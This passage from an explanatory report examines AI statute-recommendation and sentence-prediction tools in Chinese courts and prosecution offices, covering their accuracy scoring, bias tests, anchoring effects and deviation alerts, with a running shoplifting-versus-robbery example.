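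The test's main weakness is that its errors are artificial. To create a wrong charge, the researchers replaced a judgment's reasoning and outcome with those from a similar case about an easily confused offence, such as fraud in place of contract fraud. Borrowed reasoning may clash with the facts in ways that a real mistake would not. If a judge in the shop case left out the push, the facts, reasoning and charge would all agree, and a model that read only the judgment could not detect the mistake.

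According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), nine Chinese prosecutors' offices piloted a system between December 2022 and June 2023 that searched criminal judgments for possible grounds to challenge them. The system could be a useful second check on convictions, but it reviews cases too late to help a suspect whom prosecutors should never have charged.

### Statute recommendation in Anhui and Shanghai

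Prosecutors also use tools that recommend an article before the charging decision. In April 2025, prosecutors' offices in Anhui, eastern China, launched a province-wide case-handling system. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists statute recommendation among the system's ten functions, along with reviewing the case file, helping to draft documents, filling in case records and detecting inconsistencies. According to official reports, the system has been used in thousands of criminal cases and has greatly reduced review time.

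Anhui was also one of ten provincial-level areas in a national pilot that began the same month, according to *Pilot program for building smart procuratorates launched* (2025) by the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads China's prosecution service. In March 2026, the Procuratorate held a national conference to promote intelligent case handling and the automatic completion of case files (*SPP advances intelligent prosecution for high-quality case handling*, 2026).

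Shanghai's "206" system, which the city's High People's Court developed with the company iFlyTek, analyses the facts of a case and recommends applicable laws. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes another function, which lets prosecutors enter the details of a case and receive similar past cases. These are easier to check than an article number alone, because the prosecutor can read them and look for the fact that makes the present case different. But if a thief pushed the victim and the details entered do not mention it, the system will probably return ordinary thefts, which will make the wrong charge look well supported.

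The same risk arises in Anhui, where one system both reviews the file and recommends the statute. If its review leaves out the push, a prosecutor who uses that review to check the recommendation will find that the two agree. The system's inconsistency check might catch the omission if the guard's statement conflicts with the police report, but not if the police report doesn't mention the push.

Faster review does not show that the recommendations are correct, and it could partly result from prosecutors reading less of the file. To check accuracy, an office should record how often prosecutors change the recommended article, and have someone who hasn't seen the recommendation recheck a random sample of the cases in which they accepted it. The number of people charged makes these checks worthwhile. Chinese prosecutors charged 1.404 million people in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's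 annual work report, *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026). If they all used such a tool and accepted a wrong article in 1% of cases, about 14,000 people a year would face the wrong charge.

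## Checking a predicted sentence

Even when the tool predicts the right article, that article still allows a wide range of sentences. Under Chinese law, theft of goods worth 4,000 yuan can lead to anything from a fine to three years in prison. No outside source gives the correct sentence, so a judge can check a prediction only by working out a sentence independently and explaining any difference.

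### How a judge builds a sentence

Structured sentencing systems start with the range in the statute and narrow it in steps. For England and Wales, the Sentencing Council divides an offence into categories of seriousness, each with its own range and starting point. The court calculates a provisional sentence from the starting point, then considers further features of the offence and the offender.

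China uses a similar method. Roberts and Pei, in *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China*, examined the national guidelines of 2014, and they regard formal guidelines as the most promising way to restrain judges' discretion. The country's highest court and its prosecution service issued the current version in 2021. It covers 23 types of crime, according to Xinhua's *China tightens use of lenient sentencing for severe crimes* (2021). A judge who follows it takes four steps:

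1. Choose a starting point within the sentencing range, from the basic facts of the offence.
2. Add time for other facts of the offence, such as a larger sum or a worse injury. The result is the baseline.
3. Raise or lower the baseline by percentages for circumstances such as a previous conviction or a confession.
4. Fix the final term in view of the whole case.

For most circumstances, the third step is simple addition. If B is the baseline in months, a the sum of the increases and m the sum of the reductions, then

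adjusted term = B × (1 + a − m)

A few circumstances, such as the defendant's youth or minor role in the crime, multiply the baseline before this sum. In the fourth step, the judge may raise or lower the adjusted term by up to 20%.

These are the guidance's main reductions for a defendant who cooperates after arrest:

| Circumstance | Reduction in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Truthful confession after arrest | Up to 20% |
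| Return of the goods or repayment of their value | Up to 30% |
| Compensation, with the victim's forgiveness | Up to 40% |
| Admitting guilt and accepting the proposed punishment | Up to 30% |
| The same, together with compensation and forgiveness | Up to 60%, or more for a minor offence |

Admitting guilt and accepting punishment is the closest Chinese equivalent of a guilty plea. It became part of criminal procedure in 2018, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate and four other national bodies issued joint opinions on it the next year. Under the guidance, a judge cannot give a further reduction for it on top of those for the confession or compensation it already includes. Otherwise, a defendant who confessed, compensated the victim and pleaded guilty could claim reductions of 20%, 40% and 30%, and serve a tenth of the baseline sentence.

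### The shop case in numbers

Suppose the man who took the goods confesses, pays the guard's medical bill, compensates the shop, obtains forgiveness from both, and accepts the prosecutor's proposed punishment. The table below shows how to calculate his sentence under both possible charges. The ranges and the spans for the starting point come from the law and the guidance. The other figures are choices a judge might reasonably make.

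| Step | Theft | Robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing range | Up to 36 months | 36 to 120 months |
| Span for the starting point | Up to 12 months | 36 to 72 months |
| Starting point chosen | 6 months | 42 months |
| Added for other facts | 2 months, for value above the local threshold | 6 months, for the guard's broken wrist |
| Baseline | 8 months | 48 months |
| Combined reduction chosen | 40% | 30% |
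| Adjusted term | 4.8 months | 33.6 months |
| Final term | 5 months | 36 months |

The reduction is smaller for robbery because, under the guidance, courts should be strict about compensation in such cases. Even so, the adjusted term falls below the statutory minimum of three years. Chinese law distinguishes a lighter punishment, which stays within the statutory range, from a mitigated one, which goes below it. Under the translation in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a defendant who confesses truthfully may receive a lighter punishment, but may receive a mitigated one only if the confession averted an especially serious consequence. This confession averted no such consequence, so the judge cannot go below 36 months.

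The judge had some freedom at every step except that last one. For theft, a 20% reduction would have given about six months and a 60% reduction about three. Zhou Guangquan (2020), a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University, doubts that prosecutors or anyone else can recommend an exact sentence, because the punishment an offender deserves is itself a range. He also argues that how precise a recommendation is, or how often courts adopt it, does not show whether the sentence is right.

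### How a tool estimates the same term

A tool that learns from past cases skips these steps and estimates the term that courts have imposed in similar cases. In a review of Chinese sentencing software, Yu Miao and colleagues (2021) describe methods including the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts old cases by a series of questions, such as whether the goods were worth more than 3,000 yuan and whether the defendant confessed. The same questions place a new case in a group of old ones, and the tree predicts that group's average sentence.

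Suppose the ten old cases most like the shop theft ended in these terms, in months: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 18. Their mean is 6.6, so a tool that predicts the mean would display seven months. Their median is 5.5. The developers' definition of error during training determines which of these a tool approximates, because the mean minimises squared errors and the median minimises absolute ones. A judge shown only "seven months" would have no sign that the 18-month term had raised the prediction.

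A judge who sees all ten terms can tell that eight of them lie between four and eight months, so the calculated five months is not unusual. The judge can also open the 18-month case and may find, for example, that the offender had several earlier convictions. Without that case, the mean drops to 5.3 months.

Cai Xilei, a law professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, recommends showing judges the spread of sentences in similar cases and the facts behind them. Such systems have run in Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel and several other countries. Cai proposes that Chinese courts keep the written guidance as their main tool and use such a system to supplement it. Showing the spread seems better than giving a single figure, although the judge still depends on the software's choice of similar cases.

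Even without the outlier, the calculation and the estimate could differ for a good reason. Peng Yali analysed how Chinese courts apply the guidance to theft and found that mitigating circumstances affected prison terms less than aggravating ones. A tool trained on such sentences would predict the smaller reductions. If courts had usually taken 20% off for cooperation like this man's, the tool would reduce the baseline of eight months to 6.4, which would accurately reflect past practice. A judge who took 40% off would still be within the guidance. The two figures may therefore differ because past courts were too harsh.

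### What the estimate leaves out

A model trained on published judgments can reflect only what courts wrote down and published. In one sample of 75 Chinese criminal judgments, only 27 explained the sentence adequately. Many others listed the circumstances and gave the term without indicating how much each circumstance counted. Publication also varies by region. In 2020, the national database had about 83% of the criminal cases that Beijing's courts decided, but only about 40% of those that Tibet's courts decided.

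A model trained on old judgments can apply a temporary policy to new cases. For example, judges in China tend to pass longer sentences during national "strike hard" campaigns against particular crimes. A model trained on those judgments keeps predicting longer sentences after the campaign ends, unless somebody removes or marks those cases.

Most forecasts also give only a number of months, but the man in the shop case will first want to know whether he is going to prison. Chinese courts can suspend a sentence of three years or less, so two defendants with the same term can receive very different punishments. According to Luo (2021), courts should consider the circumstances of the crime, the offender's remorse, the danger of reoffending, and the effect on the offender's community under the guidance on suspending a sentence. A forecast may also leave out the fine. Peng found the guidance inadequate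 on fines, so a judge has less to check a predicted fine against.

The facts of a case can also fit an offence that makes the defendant seem more blameworthy than they are. Zhao Chunhua ran a stall in Tianjin where visitors shot at balloons with air guns, some of which met the legal definition of a firearm. In 2016, a court sentenced her to three and a half years for illegal possession of guns. She meant no harm, and the sentence caused a public outcry. A tool that matched her case with others by charge and number of guns could not have accounted for how much she differed from the other defendants. Wang Yijue (2025) argues more generally that a precise prediction is not necessarily a just sentence.

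### How close counts as correct

Researchers score predicted terms in several ways, which can rank the same predictions differently. The CAIL2018 competition used the logarithmic distance d between the predicted and imposed terms, with one month added to each. A prediction earned full marks up to a distance of 0.2 and lost a fifth of the marks for each further 0.2. If the logarithm is natural, a prediction of 44 months earns full marks when the court imposed 36, as commentators often say, because ln(45) − ln(37) is about 0.196. The table applies the formula to the robbery version of the shop case.

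| Prediction, where the court gave 36 months | Error in months | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 6 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 44 months | 8 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 45 months | 9 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| 60 months | 24 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 120 months | 84 | 1.18 | 0 |

The formula measures proportional error rather than the difference in months. This is defensible, because a two-month error matters more in a sentence of five months than in one of ten years. For the shop theft, a prediction of seven months against the court's five would score 0.8, although it is only two months out. Judges also disagree with each other, as the 123 retired judges did in the comparison with language models, so it is unreasonable to expect a tool to match every sentence exactly.

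If the court adopted a prediction of 44 months in place of 36, the defendant's prison sentence would be eight months, or 22%, longer. The effect could be much greater, because the court can suspend a sentence of 36 months but not one of 44. A defendant who might have gone home would instead spend more than three years in prison. The prediction of 30 months also gets full marks, although it is below the legal minimum for robbery and the court could not impose it without a ground for mitigation.

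The formula can ignore a difference that matters greatly to the defendant, as Zhao's case shows. In 2017, an appeal court replaced her sentence of three and a half years with a suspended sentence of three years, and she went free. A tool that had predicted the original 42 months would still have received a full score against the new sentence, with a distance of 0.15.

Scores based on intervals have a different flaw. Suppose a classifier puts every term of more than three and up to five years in one interval. If it predicts that interval, the prediction counts as correct whether the court imposes 37 months or 60. If the court imposes 36 months, the prediction counts as wrong, although it may be only a month out. Exact matching counts predictions of 35 months and 100 months as equally wrong, which partly explains the low scores for prison terms in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

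A court choosing a tool would learn more from errors measured in months, reported separately for each offence and for short and long terms. It should also ask how often the prediction fell on the wrong side of a legal boundary, such as the minimum for the offence or the three-year limit for suspension. None of the usual scores counts those mistakes separately.

### Xiao Baogong and Little Judge Bao

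*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) traces the idea of sentencing software in China to scholars in the 1980s and dates the first completed system to 1993. In 2006, a district court in Shandong province worked with technology companies on its own software.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists two current products. Prosecutors and judges use the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System, which suggests penalties based on case details and earlier judgments, and they are free to reject its suggestions. A district prosecutors' office in Guangdong and various courts have used Little Judge Bao since 2022. These are probably the same product, because "Little Judge Bao" is a natural translation of 小包公 (Xiao Baogong), which refers to a Song dynasty official famous for his fairness. A buyer who saw the two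 names in separate reports could mistake them for independent evidence that such tools are popular.

The name now covers several services. Sun Yat-sen University's library guide (2025) describes a platform for statistical research on judgments that also searches for similar cases and legislation. The guide does not list sentence prediction among the functions the university has bought. A court that already subscribes should check which services its licence covers.

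The sentence predictor follows the steps of the guidance more closely than a text classifier does. The user selects the place, the offence, the facts that affect the baseline and then the aggravating and mitigating circumstances from lists. The software combines national and local guidance with data from past judgments and displays its working. One published example looks like this:

| Line in the output | Value |
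|---|---|
| Sentencing range | 3 to 10 years |
| Starting figure | 66 to 69 months |
| Added for the amount of money | 1 month |
| Baseline | 67 to 70 months |
| Reduction allowed by the guidance | 0 to 60% |
| Reduction that the software applied | 60% |
| Recommended sentence | 27 to 28 months |

This display is much easier to check than a bare number, and it should make a judge suspicious of the result. The final range looks precise because it is only a month wide, but it depends on a 60% reduction, the maximum allowed, which the software chose. A 40% reduction from the same baseline gives 40 to 42 months, more than a year longer. The user can change the percentage, so the judge should decide what reduction the case deserves and enter that.

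The recommendation is also below the three-year minimum. The circumstances in the example include a guilty plea, a confession and compensation, which normally justify only a lighter sentence within the range. To go below the minimum, the judge would need a separate legal ground, such as voluntary surrender to the police, and none appears in these lines.

When the software works from a list of circumstances, it can consider only what appears on that list. If the man in the shop had stolen medicine for a sick child, the user might find no box for that motive. The user also makes legal judgements when filling in the form. Ticking "confession" for a man who admitted taking the goods but denied pushing the guard would settle a disputed point in his favour, and the output would not show that the point was disputed.

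### Other tools in China and Malaysia

Some Chinese courts use simpler software. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar past cases. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Shanghai's 206 system extracts the statutory penalty, the baseline and the final sentence from case documents and learns from them. If it also displayed its predicted baseline, a judge could see whether they disagreed with the system about the seriousness of the offence or about the later adjustments.

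A judge may also receive a tool's figure without knowing it. Chinese prosecutors have to recommend a sentence to the court, and Guo and Yang write that prosecutors use AI to bring those recommendations closer to what judges decide. When the defendant has admitted guilt and accepted the punishment, the Criminal Procedure Law generally requires judges to adopt the recommendation. In the cities that tested this procedure from 2016 to 2018, judges adopted it in more than 90% of such cases. A prosecutor who copies a figure from the software can therefore largely determine the sentence, even if the judge never uses the tool.

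Zhou argues that a judge may change a recommended sentence when the defence lawyer raises a well-founded objection, even if the defendant has agreed to it. A lawyer can hardly raise such an objection without seeing how the prosecutor arrived at the figure. A court should therefore ask prosecutors to state whether software produced the recommended term and, if so, to attach the factors they entered.

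Outside China, the best-known example is in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo. Their courts introduced a tool in February 2020 that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. Its developer trained it on cases from the two states between 2014 and 2019, with race removed from the data. In one of the first drug cases, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu imposed a different sentence from the one the tool recommended.

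That departure shows that at least one magistrate did not feel bound by the recommendation, but not whose figure was better. The small number of local cases is a more general concern. Five years of judgments from two states may include few defendants with the same drug, a similar quantity and a similar record, and adding one case to so few can change the average a great deal.

### Tests for bias

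Race can still affect predictions after it is removed from the data, because an address or occupation can carry some of the same information. The company behind Little Judge Bao says the system uses only factors from the official guidance and leaves out gender and socioeconomic status. But a language model that reads the full text of a case processes every personal detail in it, relevant or not.

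In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details change the sentence a model gives. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 characteristics that should make no legal difference. Some describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity and education. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time. The resulting dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions of case facts. They excluded offences for which a characteristic could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

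Sixteen language models then predicted the defendants' sentences, and Hu and colleagues measured three faults. Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the predicted sentence changes when the characteristic does. Bias is a change in a consistent direction, such as longer terms for men. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's predictions are further from the court's sentences for one group than for another. A model can be biased without being more inaccurate for one group. If courts gave men and women 150 months each and a model predicted 100 for men and 200 for women, the model would be heavily biased but equally inaccurate for both groups.

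To measure bias, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is

ln(sentence + 1) = c + α × (changed characteristic)

where c is a separate constant for each judgment, so that the comparison is always between versions of the same case. The coefficient α is the effect of the change. An α of 0.05, for example, would turn a 36-month sentence into one of about 38 months. An effect of that size is invisible in any single case but would matter over thousands.

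All 16 models showed serious unfairness of some kind, and the biases were strongest for demographic characteristics. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' tended to be more biased, so a court can't treat a high accuracy score as evidence of fairness. A plausible explanation is that a model that reproduces real sentences well also reproduces the disparities in them. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer than the others. The models available now are more capable than any in this test, but a supplier who claims they are also fairer should have results from a comparable test.

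Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two habits of human judgement: the tendency to think better of people's character because they have been victims, and the halo effect, in which one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influences unrelated judgements. Liu gave the models short invented cases that differed in a single detail, and averaged ten valid answers for each version when the model produced that many.

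In the victim test, a student named Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or accidentally breaks it. Every model rated Lucia's character higher when the iPad broke, even though the accident is not evidence of her morals. The increase was between 0.5 and 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 in an earlier experiment with people. The models did not have to choose a sentence, so the test is only indirect evidence that a sympathetic victim would lead a model to punish an offender more severely.

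Only one of Liu's cases included a request for a prison term. The defendant, either a doctor or a receptionist, had systematically stolen from patients.

| Model | Receptionist | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years | About 2 months longer |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years | Under 1 month shorter |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years | About 13 months longer |
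| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years | About 3 months shorter |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in this case. People in an earlier study gave defendants with prestigious jobs sentences about eight months longer, so most of the models were less affected by occupation than people were.

Even DeepSeek's 13-month difference may not reflect bias. A doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses a greater trust than a receptionist does, and many legal systems allow a longer sentence for that. Hu and colleagues excluded cases of this kind for the same reason. With only ten answers per version, the smaller differences could also be due to chance. The spread between answers to the same question is more worrying. In another of Liu's cases, models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10.

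A court can run a small version of these tests on its own tool. Staff could take twenty closed cases, change the defendant's sex or home province, and compare the predicted terms. They should submit each version several times, because language models can give different answers to identical text, and this random variation could look like bias or hide it.

### Checks before relying on a figure

A judge who has a predicted term and the case file can make these checks in order:

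1. **Legal limits.** Look up the sentencing range for the charge that the evidence supports. If the figure is below the minimum, identify the legal ground for going below it, or discard the figure.
2. **An independent calculation.** Write down a starting point, a baseline and each adjustment. The judge should do this before looking at the prediction, where possible, because of anchoring.
3. **The tool's inputs.** Compare the facts and circumstances that the tool processed with the evidence. Look for a circumstance that is missing, disputed or counted twice.
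4. **Similar cases.** Ask for the range of past sentences as well as the single figure. Read the closest cases and the most extreme ones, and check that the law has not changed since.
5. **Known error.** Find out how far the tool is usually out, in months, for this offence and for terms of this length. If it is typically six months out, a difference of two months from the judge's own figure means nothing.
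6. **The rest of the sentence.** Decide separately whether to suspend the term and what fine to impose.

In the shop case, the judge calculated five months for theft and the tool predicted seven. The third check might show that nobody entered the compensation, so the prediction was based on the wrong facts. If the inputs were right, the fourth check might lead the judge to the 18-month case that raised the average. The judge might also find that the five-month calculation was wrong, perhaps because it missed an earlier conviction, and should then correct it and record the reason. If none of the checks finds a fact or rule that explains the extra two months, the judge has no reason to add them.

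## When the expert sees the prediction, and what happens when they depart from it

In the shop case, the judge worked out a sentence of five months before looking at the tool's figure of seven, and so could compare the two. If the judge had seen "seven months" from the start, they might have picked a slightly higher starting point or a smaller reduction and arrived at six. The guidance allows all of these choices, so nothing in the file would show that the prediction had influenced the sentence, and the judge might sincerely deny that it had.

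A court can reduce this risk by changing when the expert sees the prediction, but each option has its own drawbacks and can fail in a different way.

| Order of work | Main cost | Protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction first | The expert's independent view | Overlooked law, beginners' mistakes | The expert copies the figure or drifts towards it |
| Expert first | The full work of deciding, plus a comparison | Anchoring | The expert defends the first answer |
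| Alert after drafting | Time spent on false alarms | Slips and unexplained outliers | Judges draft to avoid alerts, and shared mistakes go unnoticed |

### Prediction first in Shanghai

Prosecutors who use Shanghai's 206 system can see a prediction before they settle on a sentence. They enter the details of a case, and the system recommends a sentence based on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) examines three ways prosecutors and judges use the system. In a summary for the University of Cologne, Wu and Lin report that, in the Shanghai prosecution service's data, cases handled with the system took 23% less time, and judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations made with its help, compared with 65.6% of the others.

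The higher acceptance rate does not show that the sentences were better. The system learned from past verdicts, so its recommendations should resemble the sentences judges usually give, which judges are more likely to accept. If the usual sentence for an offence were too harsh, a tool that reproduced it would still have a high acceptance rate. Judges can also consult the 206 system, so some of the agreement may arise because the prosecutor and the judge have read the same prediction.

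Assisted cases may also have been easier. As an invented example, suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the system, and that 86% of the assisted cases were simple but only 52% of the others were. The acceptance rates would then be 75.8% and 65.6%, the same as the reported figures, even though the system had no effect. Easier cases could also explain part of the time saved. The comparison uses office data, whereas researchers have run randomised trials of risk assessments and of JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges in Pakistan.

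Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives reason to worry about the recommendations that judges accepted. Prosecutors who saw the system's figure first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the case details might have justified a different sentence. They sometimes gave the figure more authority than it deserved. This is evidence of anchoring among practising prosecutors, though the fieldwork does not measure how many months anchoring adds to or removes from a sentence.

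The same fieldwork describes prosecutors using predictions in plea talks. Cases in which the defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment now make up 87% of criminal cases in China. A prosecutor may show the defendant a forecast of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a plea. The forecast then anchors the defendant, who has no access to the system and cannot tell whether three years is a concession.

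A prosecutor's plea offer that matches the forecast sentence may give the defendant no more than the usual reduction for pleading guilty. If most defendants in the tool's past cases pleaded guilty, their sentences already include that reduction, and a tool that does not separate those cases from contested ones will forecast the usual sentence after a plea. Before anyone shows a forecast to a defendant, the prosecutor's office should establish whether the forecast assumes a plea and what it would be without one.

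Showing the prediction first may help a prosecutor notice an overlooked provision before building a case on the wrong one. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, an early account in The Diplomat of Chinese systems that recommend similar cases, reported that experienced judges found them unnecessary, while inexperienced judges were willing to learn from them. But beginners are also the least able to tell when a recommendation is wrong. According to The Decoder, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has warned that such systems push a judge's own experience and training into the background and make people dependent on technology. A junior judge who always starts from the prediction may get little practice at working out a sentence.

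### Do people defer to a machine more than to a judge?

Anchoring would be less of a problem if people gave less weight to advice because it came from software. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested whether they do in two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, in Japan, where lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both verdict and sentence.

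In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other she was fed up with his chronic illness. The researchers told half the participants that a judge had chosen prison and an AI had chosen a suspended sentence, and the other half the reverse. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

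The average was 3.43 when the husband had been violent and 5.20 when he had only been ill. It made no significant difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. In the second experiment, about a man who killed his mother, the averages were 3.64 when she was terminally ill and wanted to die, and 5.98 when he resented her pressure to leave the house. Participants again favoured neither source.

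These results suggest that lay judges would not dismiss a forecast merely because software produced it, but they do not show that lay judges would resist its influence. Every participant saw one recommendation for prison and one for a suspended sentence, so the two could have cancelled each other out, and there was no comparison group that decided without recommendations. A judge using a prediction tool normally sees only one prediction.

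The analysis also excluded participants who failed a check that they had read the case properly, which left samples of 787 and 860. Such exclusions are normal in online research, but these removed more than half of the participants, and careless readers are the people most likely to accept a recommendation without checking it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about automation bias in a hurried court.

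### Expert first, and who writes the reasons

Wu and Lin's summary recommends that judges form an initial opinion before they consult an AI system. The software should store that opinion so that the judge can add to it but not overwrite it. Otherwise, a judge could enter a rough figure to unlock the prediction and replace the figure afterwards.

If the figures differ, the judge should change the first one only to account for a fact or legal provision that was left out of it. In the shop case, choosing six months because it is the midpoint would not meet that standard.

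Having the judge record a figure before seeing the software's prediction fails if the judge has already seen a number elsewhere, such as in a prosecutor's recommendation that came from the software. A clerk could withhold the recommendation until the judge has recorded a figure, but this would help less in plea cases, where the judge generally has to adopt the recommendation.

Deciding first can also make judges too attached to their initial decision. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, examine this risk in Shenzhen, where a court has systematically used a language model to write judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li argue that this process may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed.

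Suppose a judge takes a dislike to the man in the shop case and decides on nine months instead of five. The model, instructed to justify that decision, produces several fluent paragraphs supporting it. The judge, who might have struggled to write those paragraphs, reads a persuasive case for the decision and becomes more confident in it. The model provides no independent check on the decision, whereas a prediction tool could at least have displayed a different figure.

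Earlier experiments make this plausible. In Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, serving Chinese judges considered a case containing material meant to make them feel negatively about the defendant. This material affected judges significantly less if they had to write down their reasons before deciding than if they decided straight away. A compulsory deliberation period had a similar benefit. Judges who delegated the writing of reasons, much as judges elsewhere leave opinions to their law clerks, had their biases reinforced.

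Liu and Li then tested their concern about AI in an experiment with real judges, which gave mixed evidence. Research on delegation makes it reasonable to infer that a language model could harden a judge's view, but their experiment does not settle whether it does. In the meantime, a court can take the simple precaution of requiring the judge to write a few lines of reasons before the model drafts anything, and asking the model for the best argument against the decision as well as the argument for it.

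Liu and Li expect the Shenzhen pattern to last however much the technology improves, because judges will remain accountable for the outcome. That may be too optimistic, since judges at one court in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, were also accountable and the software's output still came before their own decision. Jiajun Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes experimental systems that draft whole opinions from templates, including the verdict. The Jiangsu judges told Luo that their platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before the judgment became final.

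### Deviation alerts in Jiangsu

The high court of Jiangsu has a platform that provides similar cases, legal references, sentencing assistance, error correction and warnings about deviating sentences. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the platform collects material from the case file automatically, compares the predicted sentence with the actual one to calculate a "deviance ratio", and issues a warning when the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

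The simplest such ratio would be

deviance ratio = |judge's term − predicted term| / predicted term

If the judge gives five months for the shop theft and the tool predicts seven, the ratio is 2/7, or about 29%. For the robbery version, a sentence of 36 months against a prediction of 44 gives 8/44, or about 18%. A 25% threshold would therefore trigger a warning for the two-month gap in the theft case but not for the eight-month gap in the robbery case. A ratio calculated only from months would also not show whether the judge had suspended the sentence. A court could set separate thresholds for short and long terms, and add a warning for any draft sentence outside the legal range.

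An alert of this kind protects well against slips, such as typing 50 months instead of 5 or forgetting to apply a reduction, because the software can flag them before the court announces the sentence. The alert is also less likely to anchor the judge than a prediction on the first page of the file, provided the judge drafted the sentence without seeing a prediction. The Jiangsu platform offers sentencing assistance as well as warnings. A judge who uses both sees the prediction first and then gets a warning if the draft sentence departs from it.

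Shanghai may be moving in the same direction. Its "digital court" project began in 2023 with warnings about flawed cases. According to a tender, the Shanghai High People's Court plans to extend the project to give judges information and assistance while they handle a case, so the software would help shape their work as well as check it.

Even a judge who has not seen the prediction can learn to avoid alerts. If the prediction is fourteen months and the threshold is 25%, any sentence from 10.5 to 17.5 months triggers no alert. A judge who would have given nine months, and who knows roughly what the software will predict, can give eleven to avoid dealing with an alert. The number of alerts would fall, and the court might take this as a sign that sentencing had become more consistent.

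An alert also depends on how the facts are described. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of AI assistance for judges, built a detector of sentencing deviations from 460,486 criminal judgments on 62 charges. The detector's description of each case came from the court's findings and reasoning in the judgment. Such a detector cannot detect a fact that the judge left out of the draft, such as the push in the shop case. A system that reads the original file, as the Jiangsu platform apparently does, is more likely to detect it.

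Wang Yijue points out that these alerts compare only the judge's final sentence with the predicted one, so they cannot show what caused the gap. The judge and the tool may have used different baselines for the seriousness of the theft, or the same baseline but different reductions for an apology. An alert that displayed the predicted baseline and each adjustment beside the judge's own would let the judge see where they differ.

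### How many alerts are right

Suppose a court passes 1,000 sentences, and 50 of them depart from usual practice without a good legal reason. If the alerts catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the other 950, the court gets 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alerts are correct.

This may seem strange for software that catches four in five of the bad sentences, but there are 19 times as many sound sentences to misfire on. In general, if p is the share of sentences out of line, c the share of those that the alerts catch, and f the rate of misfires on the rest, then

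share of alerts that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The next table keeps the same alert system and changes only the number of sentences out of line.

| Out of line, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Nobody knows the true number for any court, because it depends on what counts as a good legal reason. Some evidence suggests it is low. In Wu Yuhao's (2021) analysis of nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, the identity of the judge explained between 5% and 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, a few departed from it markedly, and even fewer did so for several offences. The study compares judges rather than individual sentences, and a judge with a normal average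 can still pass an odd sentence. But it gives a court little reason to assume that outliers are common.

Judges who receive mostly false alerts might start to dismiss them unread, which would waste the 40 correct ones. Or they might change the sentence after every alert, which would correct 40 sentences but put 95 sound ones at risk. A court therefore should not treat frequent changes after alerts as a sign of success.

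The absence of an alert can also mislead a judge. In the original example, 865 sentences pass without an alert, and ten of those are out of line with past sentences. The absence of an alert is therefore good evidence that a sentence resembles past ones, but it doesn't confirm that the sentence is correct, because past practice may have been wrong.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. If the alerts caught only 60% of the bad sentences but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, 30 of 49 alerts would be right, and 20 bad sentences would go unflagged instead of ten. Wu Yuhao suggests concentrating on judges whose sentences differ markedly from the norm, especially across several offences. This makes statistical sense because the peculiarities of individual cases tend to average out over hundreds of cases. But it also means that someone in the court keeps a record of how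 severe each judge is, which itself puts pressure on judges to conform.

### Answering to the court's leaders

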